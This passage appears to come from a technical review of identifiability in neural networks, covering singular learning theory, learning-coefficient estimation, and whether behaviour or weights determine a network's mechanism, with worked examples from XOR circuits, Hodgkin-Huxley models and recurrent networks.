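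Sommer and Rügamer collect results for image networks with 11 million to 73 million weights, where sampling predicted at least as well as ordinary training or ensembles of trained networks. In one experiment, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of Llama 3, a language model. The sampled version was better at recognising unfamiliar text, scoring 0.95 instead of 0.80 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but its loss on English text rose from 4.20 to 4.40. Sommer and Rügamer advocate sampling but accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation. Their comparisons measure only predictions, so they are not evidence that sampling recovers weights.

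Kobialka and colleagues found in their experiments that predictive scores stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, which they take as a sign that sampling can characterise the posterior in practice. The result suggests that more chains of the same kind would add little to the predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the chains had found every kind of function that fits the data.

An analyst who needs to compare weights can remove the known symmetries before sampling. Requiring the ten biases to be in increasing order keeps one of every 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. If the prior treats all neurons alike, this does not change the distribution over functions. Fixing the length of each ReLU neuron's incoming weights removes the rescaling symmetry, but it can change the prior on functions. With standard Gaussian priors on a and w, the prior density of aw is infinite at zero. Fixing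 w = 1 and keeping the Gaussian prior on a makes the prior on aw Gaussian, with finite density at zero.

Removing the exact symmetries is unnecessary for predictions alone, because every symmetric copy computes the same function and a chain that explores one copy thoroughly is enough. It also doesn't address parameter settings that compute only nearly the same function, or singular points.

### Where the Gaussian approximation breaks down

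The solutions for the ReLU neuron with aw = 6 form a smooth curve, and a Gaussian can at least describe a short piece of it. Now take

y = a·tanh(wx)

and suppose that the true function is zero. The network computes zero if a = 0 or w = 0, so the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. On either line away from the crossing, the Fisher matrix has rank 1. At the crossing both derivatives vanish and its rank is 0. The full curvature is zero there as well, since the fit is perfect and the residual term contributes nothing. No ellipse has the shape of a cross.

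Near the origin tanh(wx) ≈ wx, so the loss above its minimum is roughly proportional to a²w². An ordinary two-parameter model would have a bowl such as a² + w² instead. The table gives the share of the square −1 ≤ a, w ≤ 1 in which each expression is below a threshold ε:

| ε | a²w² below ε | a² + w² below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

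The bowl's share shrinks in proportion to ε, and the cross's share in proportion to √ε times a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient, λ, which is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the cross. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ = d/2.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses λ to describe Bayesian inference in models like this one. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the algebraic definition. It uses a change of coordinates that makes the loss near the solution a product of powers, u₁ᵏ¹u₂ᵏ² and so on, and scales volume by u₁ʰ¹u₂ʰ², up to a factor that is never zero. Then λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ.

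For a²w², no change of variables is needed. Both k's are 2 and both h's are 0, so λ = 1/2. For the bowl, substituting w = av gives a²(1 + v²) with a volume factor of a, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. At the crossing, λ is 1/2, whereas half the parameter count is 1 and half the Fisher rank is 0.

The error affects model comparison. The Bayesian information criterion penalises a model by (d/2) log N for N observations, but the correct leading term is λ log N. With 1,000 observations, the criterion would understate the support for the tanh model by a factor of about √1,000 ≈ 32, ignoring smaller terms.

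### Estimating λ near trained weights

The local learning coefficient at a weight setting w* applies the same definition within a small neighbourhood of w*, where w* has the lowest loss. For a large network nobody can carry out the algebra, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the standard estimator for a transformer:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

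Here n is the number of data points. The sampler draws weights w with density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss, β sets how strongly the samples favour low loss, and γ keeps them close to w*. In an ordinary bowl, each direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so d directions give λ̂ = d/2, as they should.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step it moves the weights downhill, using a gradient from a small batch of data, and adds random noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing nβ. If nβ is small, the sampler may move into a different basin of the loss. Increasing it keeps the sampler local but makes the estimate noisier, and the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(nβ).

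The estimate approaches the true value of 0.5 very slowly. If the excess loss is exactly a²w² on the square above, the estimator would give about 0.39 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000, even with perfect sampling.

### Reading internal structure from λ

Two networks can compute the same function and have different local learning coefficients. Take two tanh neurons,

y = a₁tanh(w₁x) + a₂tanh(w₂x),

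and suppose that the true function is tanh(x). One solution uses only the first neuron, with a₁ = w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w₂ = 3. The loss rises quadratically if a₁, w₁ or a₂ changes, and each of these contributes 1/2. Changing w₂ has no effect, so λ = 3/2.

Another solution uses two identical neurons, with a₁ = a₂ = 1/2 and w₁ = w₂ = 1. The total outgoing weight and the average incoming weight each contribute 1/2 to λ. Moving w₁ and w₂ apart by δ changes the function only in proportion to δ², so the loss rises as δ⁴ and this direction contributes 1/4. Shifting outgoing weight from one neuron to the other doesn't change the loss, so it contributes nothing, and λ = 5/4.

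Behavioural data cannot distinguish these solutions, but someone with access to the weights could by estimating λ. The posterior probability near a solution shrinks roughly as N^(−λ), so with 10,000 observations the split solution gains a relative factor of about 10, ignoring constants that depend on the prior.

On this basis, *Patterning* (2026) makes the strong claim that the coefficient measures a solution's complexity and determines which algorithm the posterior favours among solutions with equal loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that the sampler itself drifts from less singular parts of the solution set towards more singular ones. This might help explain why noisy training finds networks that generalise, although the theory does not cover activations such as ReLU. Other researchers use λ to study grokking, in which a network begins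 to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

According to the theory, the posterior favours low λ when there is enough data, but λ alone cannot identify a network's internal mechanism. In the two-neuron example, λ is 3/2 whether the idle neuron has w₂ = 3 or w₂ = 5. In the cross, λ is 1/2 both at the crossing and elsewhere on the lines, and only the logarithmic factor differs. A change in λ during training therefore shows at most that something in the network has changed. An ordinary training run also does not necessarily end where the posterior has most of its probability.

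The estimates are also open to doubt. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning before it was numerically stable. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge and is difficult to check without known values for comparison.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows how much estimates of the learning coefficient, λ, depend on the sampler's settings. For a small network, a calibrated sampler gave λ = 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings carried over from elsewhere gave 157 ± 57, with an R̂ of 1.30. The estimate for a single dead unit was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. An estimate for one block of the network was 147, higher than the calibrated value for the whole network. These two estimates may not be comparable, because in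 an ordinary model λ is half the number of parameters, so the value for a part could not exceed the value for the whole.

Exact results provide some ground truth, but only for restricted models. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues developed an algorithm that handles any polynomial loss with two parameters. They applied it to polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in each layer and found that adding layers could lower λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for larger networks with smooth activations, because an earlier bound could be far from the known values at singular points.

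### Testing one chosen quantity

An investigator seldom needs every weight, and may want only a prediction at a new input, the slope of the function or the contribution of one group of neurons. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) gives a criterion for when the observations determine such a quantity locally. Let Φ be the list of observations and Q the quantity of interest. Suppose that the derivative of Φ has constant rank near a given setting of the weights. Then Q is a smooth function of Φ near that setting exactly when, throughout a neighbourhood of it, every small change to the weights that leaves Φ unchanged to first order also leaves Q unchanged to first order.

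For the ReLU neuron, the only undetectable change is in the direction (a, −w):

| Quantity Q | Rate of change of Q in that direction | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| aw | wa − aw = 0 | yes |
| a | a | no |
| a² + w² | 2(a² − w²) | no |

The last row shows why the condition must hold throughout a neighbourhood. The value of a² + w² varies along the ridge, but its rate of change is zero at a = w, so a test at that point alone would wrongly accept it as identifiable. Weight decay pushes trained networks towards such points. The constant-rank requirement is also needed to rule out the crossing in the tanh example.

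Descours and Lacour prove the criterion for a wide network with one hidden layer, using a mean-field description, which represents the network by the distribution of its neurons' parameters. Reordering the neurons leaves this distribution unchanged, so the description removes the reordering symmetry. Their example is a network that has learned a temperature field θ from measurements at different places and times. Heat spreads according to ∂θ/∂t = D∇²θ, where D is the material's thermal diffusivity and ∇²θ measures how the temperature curves in space. The best-fitting D is the inner product of ∂θ/∂t and ∇²θ, divided by the squared size of ∇²θ. D can therefore be computed from the network's function, even if the distribution of weights remains unknown.

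That example is easy, since D depends only on the function. The criterion is more useful when there are few observations, because an analyst can use it before any reconstruction to find which quantities they don't determine. For a finite network, the analyst can compute the derivatives of the observed outputs with respect to the weights, at several nearby weight settings, and check whether the gradient of Q is a linear combination of them. Descours and Lacour do not address stability or conditioning, so a quantity that meets the criterion may still be practically unidentifiable. To check that, the analyst could compute a profile for Q itself, fixing its value and refitting all the weights.

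Sometimes the quantity of interest is the role of a particular neuron, which reordering makes unidentifiable. Designers can try to remove the ambiguity by making the neurons unequal from the start. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study layers whose effective weights are

F + D ⊙ W.

F and D are fixed matrices, identical in every training run, W contains the trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable if independent runs assign the same features to the same neurons. Identifiability in this sense differs from identification by behaviour because it depends on the architecture and on training's bias toward small weights.

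Making neurons unequal does not always determine which neuron learns which feature. For example, if two pixels are identical in every image, and one neuron receives only the first pixel while another receives only the second, the neurons are no longer exactly symmetric, but they can still swap functions on real images without needing larger weights. Bürgin and colleagues measure how much larger the trainable weights must become for two neurons to swap functions. If the increase is near zero, a feature can appear on different neurons in different training runs.

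They tested this by averaging the weights of independently trained networks, which works only if corresponding neurons have similar roles. On image data, removing the exact symmetries with F set to zero was not enough, because the averaged networks still performed badly. With large fixed weights in F, averaging worked for fully connected networks and partly for convolutional ones. On artificial data, they kept the large fixed weights and changed the number of directions in which the inputs varied. Accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points with two directions, 15.7 with eight and 6.1 with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

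Large fixed weights also limit what a network can learn. When they dominate, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random, untrained hidden neurons. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot approximate some functions well.

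## Whether behaviour identifies the mechanism

An investigator can know a network's mechanism (its internal states and the rules that turn them into outputs) without recovering its weights, because many weight settings implement the same mechanism. Some of these settings differ only in the order and scaling of the neurons, and networks of different sizes can also share a mechanism.

Recovering the weights is not enough either. The weights specify all the arithmetic, but people who ask for a mechanism usually want a shorter account of what the hidden quantities represent, and the same arithmetic can support conflicting accounts. Take a network that computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

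h₁ = [2a + b]₊ and h₂ = [a + 2b]₊

g₁ = [(h₁ + h₂)/3]₊ and g₂ = [(h₁ + h₂)/3 − 1]₊

y = g₁ − 2g₂

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | g₁ | g₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the second layer, g₁ is positive when a or b is 1, and g₂ is positive only when both are. What the first layer does depends on the thresholds above which we count h₁ and h₂ as "on". If both thresholds are 1.5, h₁ represents a and h₂ represents b, so the first layer copies the inputs and the second does the logic. If the thresholds are 0.5 for h₁ and 2.5 for h₂, h₁ already represents "a or b" and h₂ represents "a and b", so the first layer does the logic and the second copies it. Both accounts are correct for all four inputs, and knowing every weight did not tell us which to choose.

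Behavioural data contain less information than the weights, so they cannot settle such questions either. They can still determine part of a mechanism, and for one common type of network they determine a hidden state almost completely.

### When output probabilities fix the last hidden state

Many classifiers and language models end with the same calculation. The network turns the input x into a vector f(x), its last hidden state, and it has a vector g(y) for each possible label or next word y. The probability of y is

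p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the probability of y by that of a reference label y₀ cancels Z(x):

log[p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension m, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input and label. The right-hand side must then be the same in both models. If m of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we can stack them as the rows of an invertible matrix L. Stacking the second model's differences for the same labels gives a matrix L′, and

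Lf(x) = L′f′(x), so f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x).

The two hidden states therefore agree up to a linear map that is the same for every input. If a linear decoder can recover a concept from the first model's last hidden state, another linear decoder can recover it from the second's. But the argument doesn't cover how the earlier layers compute that state.

It also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions become arbitrarily close as a scale factor grows, without their hidden states becoming linearly related. For example, suppose that in the first model the labels A, B, C and D have vectors of length ρ pointing east, north, west and south, and each input has a hidden state of length 1 pointing in its label's direction. The second model is the same except that B and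 C swap directions.

With ρ = 10, both models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999. They differ only in the probabilities they give to very unlikely answers. For an input of type A, the first model gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the second gives it about 1 in 485 million. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is about 0.0005 at ρ = 10 and about 0.00000004 at ρ = 20.

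The hidden states, however, stay equally different. A is opposite C in the first model and opposite B in the second, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. The best linear map accounts for only half of the variance in the second model's hidden states, whatever the value of ρ. An observer who could read exact log-probabilities would distinguish the models immediately, but an observer who saw only sampled answers would need about 22,000 of them, on average, to see the first model answer B to an input of type A.

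### Recovered gates, wrong dynamics

Even a well-recovered hidden state gives only half of a mechanism, because the investigator also needs the rule by which it changes. The study of simulated nerve cells by Zang and colleagues tested the two separately. Write x for any one of the three Hodgkin-Huxley gates, n, m and h. It follows the rule

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V).

The gate moves towards a steady value x∞ with a time constant τ, and both depend on the voltage V. The sodium gate m responds fastest because its time constants are very short.

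The researchers simulated 2,600 trajectories from current-clamp experiments, which inject a chosen current and record the voltage, and voltage-clamp experiments, which impose a voltage and record the current. The models received 15 milliseconds of current and voltage and had to predict the response over the next 20 milliseconds. The researchers withheld the gates, their number and their equations from both training and model selection. They did build some physical structure into each model, giving it K hidden quantities that relaxed at voltage-dependent rates and fed into a current equation like the real one.

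After fixing each model, they applied four tests:

1. Check how well the model predicts the response.
2. Fit a decoder from the hidden quantities and the voltage to the true gates, and test it on new trajectories from the kinds of experiment used in training.
3. Apply the same decoder to four new kinds of experiment.
4. Use the decoder to translate the model's internal rates of change into rates for the gates, and compare these with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

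The table shows the results of the first and third tests, averaged over five training runs. Prediction error is relative to the standard deviation of the response, and R² is the share of variance the decoder explains.

| K | Prediction error | Gate R², new kinds of experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | not tested |
| 2 | 0.552 | not tested |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.443 | 0.601 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.806 |
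| 6 | 0.395 | 0.841 |

Prediction improved sharply up to K = 3, the true number of gates, where the five runs also reached almost the same accuracy. In the second test, the decoder reached an R² of 0.995 at K = 3. A single hidden quantity plus the voltage already gave 0.937 in one set of matched runs, so this score is less impressive than it looks. The gates are correlated along familiar trajectories, so a decoder can interpolate between them. When the experiments changed, R² at K = 3 dropped to 0.378, and the models needed five or six hidden quantities to do well.

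The fourth test produced the largest gap. These are the results for the fast gate m under voltage clamp, with both columns computed on the same samples:

| K | R² for the value of m | R² for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

The slower gates did better, with rate scores of about 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h at K = 3. To check that the test could be passed, the researchers applied known transformations to the true gates and ran the same procedure on them. The rate of m then scored 0.995 under a linear transformation and 0.970 under a nonlinear one. The gap also appeared in S4D, a general-purpose sequence model rather than the researchers' own architecture. S4D transferred best to new experiments, with a gate R² of 0.916, but its rate score for m was only about 0.41.

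The learned dynamics also differed from the real ones in two ways. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the rate of change of m depends only on m and the voltage, but in the trained models the other hidden quantities also helped to predict it, raising R² by about 0.15. When the imposed voltage jumped, the decoded m typically jumped by 0.21 to 0.25 at once because the decoder uses the voltage directly, whereas the true m typically moved by about 0.03 in one time step.

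### How a small error becomes a large one

An exact identity explains how a decoder can be right about a gate's value and wrong about its rate. Write x̂ for the decoded value and e = x̂ − x for its error. At a fixed voltage, the Hodgkin-Huxley rule is linear in x, so applying it to x̂ instead of x changes the result by exactly −e/τ. The error in the rate is therefore

(decoded rate − true rate) = (decoded rate − Hodgkin-Huxley rate at x̂) − e/τ.

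Suppose the decoded value is 0.01 too high. For a gate with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the last term is −0.002 per millisecond. For a gate with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, it is −0.1 per millisecond, fifty times as large. In the voltage-clamp samples, the time constant of m ranged from 0.008 to 0.5 milliseconds. In the half of the samples with the shortest time constants, the decoded and true rates were almost uncorrelated, although the decoded values were as accurate as in the other half.

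The two terms can also cancel. Two decoders can be equally accurate for a gate's value but differ greatly in their accuracy for its rate of change. If the decoded value is always 0.01 too high, its rate of change is exactly right, because a constant offset has no slope. If the error instead oscillates between +0.01 and −0.01 with a period of 0.1 milliseconds, the decoded value is still never off by more than 0.01, but its rate of change can be off by about 0.6 per millisecond.

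In one analysis of the K = 3 models, the amplified decoding error was 0.68 of the typical size of the true rate, the other term was 0.21, and the combined error was 0.71. Most of the discrepancy came from small errors in the decoded gate, so the decoder, rather than the model, could be responsible for part of it. Zang and colleagues tried larger decoders, which did not reliably eliminate the discrepancy. They also trained decoders to match the rates as well as the values, but these became less accurate about the gates, and none did well on both. They limit their conclusion to the models and decoders they tested.

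The models were also imperfect predictors. At K = 3, the error under current clamp was about three-quarters of the response's standard deviation, and the models predicted the correct number of spikes in only 32% of test windows. A model that matched the behaviour exactly might have needed the right dynamics for m. The study therefore shows that accurate decoding is weak evidence of having found the mechanism, but it does not prove that current and voltage leave the mechanism undetermined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise distinguishes the problem of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well, from the problem of reporting that a concept can be decoded as evidence that the network computes it.

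Comparing two simpler models shows how a different kind of experiment can expose wrong dynamics. Both models learned equations for their hidden states, but only one received the experimenter's command as an input. Their gate scores in new experiments were nearly the same, 0.735 with the command and 0.740 without it. Under voltage clamp, the score for the rates was 0.63 with the command and −0.12 without it, which is worse than always guessing the average.

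### One task, several solutions

Zang and colleagues could compare their models with a known mechanism. When the mechanism is unknown, researchers can train many networks on the same task and check whether they all learn the same one.

Under the rule dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁, a point starting at (1, 0) moves around a circle at speed ω. It can reach (0, 1) after ten units of time by making a quarter turn, one and a quarter turns, or two and a quarter turns. Someone who checks only its position at time 10 cannot tell which of these values of ω produced the motion.

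Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 recurrent networks on this task, each with two tanh neurons and four weights. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself. Some networks came to rest near the target, some kept cycling, and some passed through the target and faded to zero. Running the networks for longer would reveal these differences.

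They then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, two pulses arrive 20 to 50 time steps apart, and the network must produce a third after the same interval. One network went through the same sequence of internal states in both intervals. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest delay, and the second moved the network back to an earlier point in it. Another network used separate sequences for the two intervals. Both did well on the trained intervals, but when the second pulse came later than in training, the first network finished its countdown and responded before that pulse arrived.

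For each task, the 400 networks fell into a few types. Activity recorded during ordinary trials partly predicted a network's type. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) had earlier surveyed thousands of recurrent networks and found much less variety in the underlying dynamics. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to their own choice of tasks and use of unexpected inputs.

Training can also hide alternative solutions by repeatedly finding the same one. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on a task with two noisy inputs, in which a cue indicates which input to add up. They used ten random seeds at each of four scales for the initial weights. All 40 networks found the same solution, in which, for each cue, the network stores the running total as a position along a line of nearly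 stationary states.

Networks can solve the same task with different mechanisms. To test this, Qian and Pehlevan trained another network with an added penalty, which grew with how well a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the new network's. Penalising prediction in the opposite direction would have let the new network keep a copy of the old solution and avoid the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. The penalised network solved the task with oscillations and did not use the line of stationary states as its memory. On another task, which required remembering three binary values, penalised networks also worked without the stable resting states that ordinary training produces. The alternative solutions performed better than the ordinary ones in some difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

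The 40 ordinary networks therefore agreed because training tends to produce simple solutions. An investigator can use that tendency to infer what ordinary training is likely to have produced, but it doesn't help with a system that was trained differently, such as a brain.

Some features of a mechanism may be stable even when the rest varies. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms on command. They scored only the frequencies in the neurons' average activity, so training could arrange the individual neurons in any way that worked. The networks switched rhythm by changing which neurons were most active, by shifting the average level of activity, or by changing the neurons' relative timing so that some oscillations cancelled out. The method used for a given pair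 of rhythms differed from run to run, but in every run the slowest rhythm had a distinct population of neurons.

Such a shared feature resembles an identifiable combination of parameters, like V/K on the saturation curve. The evidence for it is weaker, because 20 runs of one training procedure sample only the solutions that this procedure tends to find. Qian and Pehlevan's 40 networks also agreed with one another, until the penalty led a new network to a different solution.

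### Many explanations of a single network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a simpler algorithm in its internal computation. They can normally inspect every weight and activation, change any of them and watch the effect. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation given this access. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained them on logic functions such as XOR, and tested two strategies.

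The first strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is removed. The investigator then interprets each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. An interpretation is consistent if the gate values read from the activations always follow from one another as the proposed algorithm requires. Both accounts of the XOR network at the start of this section are consistent in this sense.

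The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test the chosen neurons, the investigator runs the network on one input, replaces their activations with their activations on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of these interventions for which the prediction is correct is called interchange intervention accuracy.

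Interventions can rule out accounts that observation cannot. In the earlier XOR network, suppose that a = 0 and b = 1, and replace h₁ with 3, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 1/3, which rounds to 0. If h₁ represents a, the output should be 0, because the replacement has the same effect as setting a to 1 when b is already 1. If h₁ represents "a or b", the output should stay at 1, because "a or b" was already true. Over all 16 such replacements, the first account predicts the rounded output correctly 14 times and the second 11 times, so both fail if an account must predict every output correctly.

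Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations for the networks they trained. One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Using a second strategy, the researchers tested only two algorithms on this network and found 159 ways to map them onto it with 100% intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

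They then repeated the search on many networks with different layer widths. The table gives the median number of explanations, leaving out networks where the search found none:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one valid placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Networks trained on more logic functions at once had fewer explanations, up to about four functions. This fits the researchers' expectation that a network trained on more functions uses its neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternatives.

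The counts grow by multiplication, so even five neurons with three possible readings each would give 243 interpretations. The circuit criterion shows only that part of a network can do the job alone. If two parts can each do it, the intact network may use both, and asking which one is the real mechanism would be a mistake. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed every intervention on the intact network. More behavioural data could not have distinguished them, since the investigators already had the complete network.

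### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their result. One is that an explanation needs only to predict behaviour or guide interventions, so several explanations can be equally good. This is reasonable if the user states in advance which predictions and interventions matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree about new data. Someone who wants to predict a network's behaviour in a new situation therefore can't ignore the alternatives.

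One could also reply that stricter criteria would eliminate most of the rival explanations. In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of a network's internal states and include a reason for leaving out each component it omits. This would rule out an explanation that describes one circuit and omits a working duplicate of it. They don't show that exactly one explanation would remain, and they compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

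The third reply is that toy networks may be unrepresentative. The researchers made a first check with a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Studies of language models have since made this reply harder to defend. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs varied but the task stayed the same, its search found circuits that had different components but could still replace one another.

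Having several circuits might be harmless if they are partial views of one redundant mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven choices an analyst could reasonably make either way produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so two careful analysts could give substantively different explanations of the same model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Non-uniqueness therefore persists in larger models, but its extent depends on the input and its importance depends on whether the rival circuits do the same thing.

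### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

It may be possible to tell whether two networks share a mechanism even if that mechanism has no unique description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers compare networks without first writing down an algorithm for either.

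Their test has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, so that each variant keeps the original mechanism.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activity into another's.
3. Check whether a network is reliably closer to its own variants than to the other network.

If the two networks share a mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If they do not, each is almost always closer to its own variant, and the score is near 0.

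Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They converted the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely the programs were related.

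They then compared language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. The Pythia family included models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so results from studying the small model might apply to the large one.

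The theory behind the test shows when similar internal activity is good evidence of a shared mechanism. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, measured by how far apart their sets of implementations are, and let R be the distance between the two networks' internal activity. Under some smoothness assumptions,

(R − error)/(S + 1) ≤ D ≤ R + κ₁ + κ₂ + error.

S measures how strongly a small change to a network's circuit can affect its internal activity. The error terms cover differences between the networks' outputs and imperfections in the measured activity. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

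Few networks fit a very detailed interpretation, so its κ is small and similar activity implies a similar mechanism. A very abstract interpretation has a large κ, and the upper bound then gives little information. At the most abstract, the interpretation is only "this network computes XOR". Every XOR network implements it, so behaviour alone can establish that two networks share it. At the most detailed, the interpretation specifies the whole circuit and has only one implementation. Whether behaviour identifies the mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the investigator wants.

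The problem that Méloux and colleagues found also affects this test. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva altered components outside the circuit that earlier studies had reported. If the model contains several circuits for the task, a component outside one may belong to another, and altering it could change the mechanism the variant was meant to preserve. The test also compares activity through linear maps, so it could classify two networks as different when they run the same algorithm but encode its quantities differently. Finally, it requires access to both networks' internal activity, which someone who can only query them does not have.

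## Inferring beliefs, goals and world models from choices

A single choice often cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. For example, the price an agent will pay for a lottery ticket fixes only the product of the probability it assigns to winning and the value it places on the prize. Researchers get further by observing many choices and assuming that the agent chooses well, given what it believes and wants. They can then write equations relating its beliefs and goals to its choices, and ask how many combinations of beliefs and goals satisfy them.

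### Prior beliefs behind a noisy estimate

Suppose that a person repeatedly judges where a light flashed along a line. The true position is s, and the person's senses supply a signal m, which is s plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The person expects positions near zero, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation σₚ. The posterior mean shrinks the signal towards zero:

estimate = wm, where w = σₚ²/(σₚ² + σ²).

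The person then points at the estimated position, with motor noise of standard deviation τ. Over many flashes at the same position, the responses have mean ws and variance w²σ² + τ². The experimenter can measure the slope w and the variance, but there are three unknowns.

Two imaginary observers, Anna and Ben, illustrate the consequence. Anna's prior has a standard deviation of 2, and her sensory and motor noise each have a standard deviation of 1. Ben has a much broader prior, more sensory noise and no motor noise.

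| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| prior variance | 4 | 10.25 |
| sensory variance | 1 | 2.5625 |
| motor variance | 1 | 0 |
| slope and variance of responses | 0.8 and 1.64 | 0.8 and 1.64 |
| the same, with σ doubled | 0.5 and 2.00 | 0.5 and 2.56 |
| the same, with σ quadrupled | 0.2 and 1.64 | 0.2 and 1.64 |

Anna's and Ben's responses have the same Gaussian distribution at every position, so no number of ordinary trials can distinguish them. Dimming the flashes until σ doubles distinguishes them, because Ben's variance rises much more than Anna's.

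The response variance also equals w(1 − w)σₚ² + τ², so the experimenter can remove τ² by subtracting the variances at two noise levels. For Anna this gives σₚ² = (2.00 − 1.64)/(0.25 − 0.16) = 4. The experimenter does not need to know beforehand how much the noise increased, because this can be calculated from the slopes. But quadrupling σ would not help, because w(1 − w) is 0.16 at both w = 0.8 and w = 0.2. Measuring Anna's motor noise in a separate task would also give σₚ² = (1.64 − 1)/0.16 = 4.

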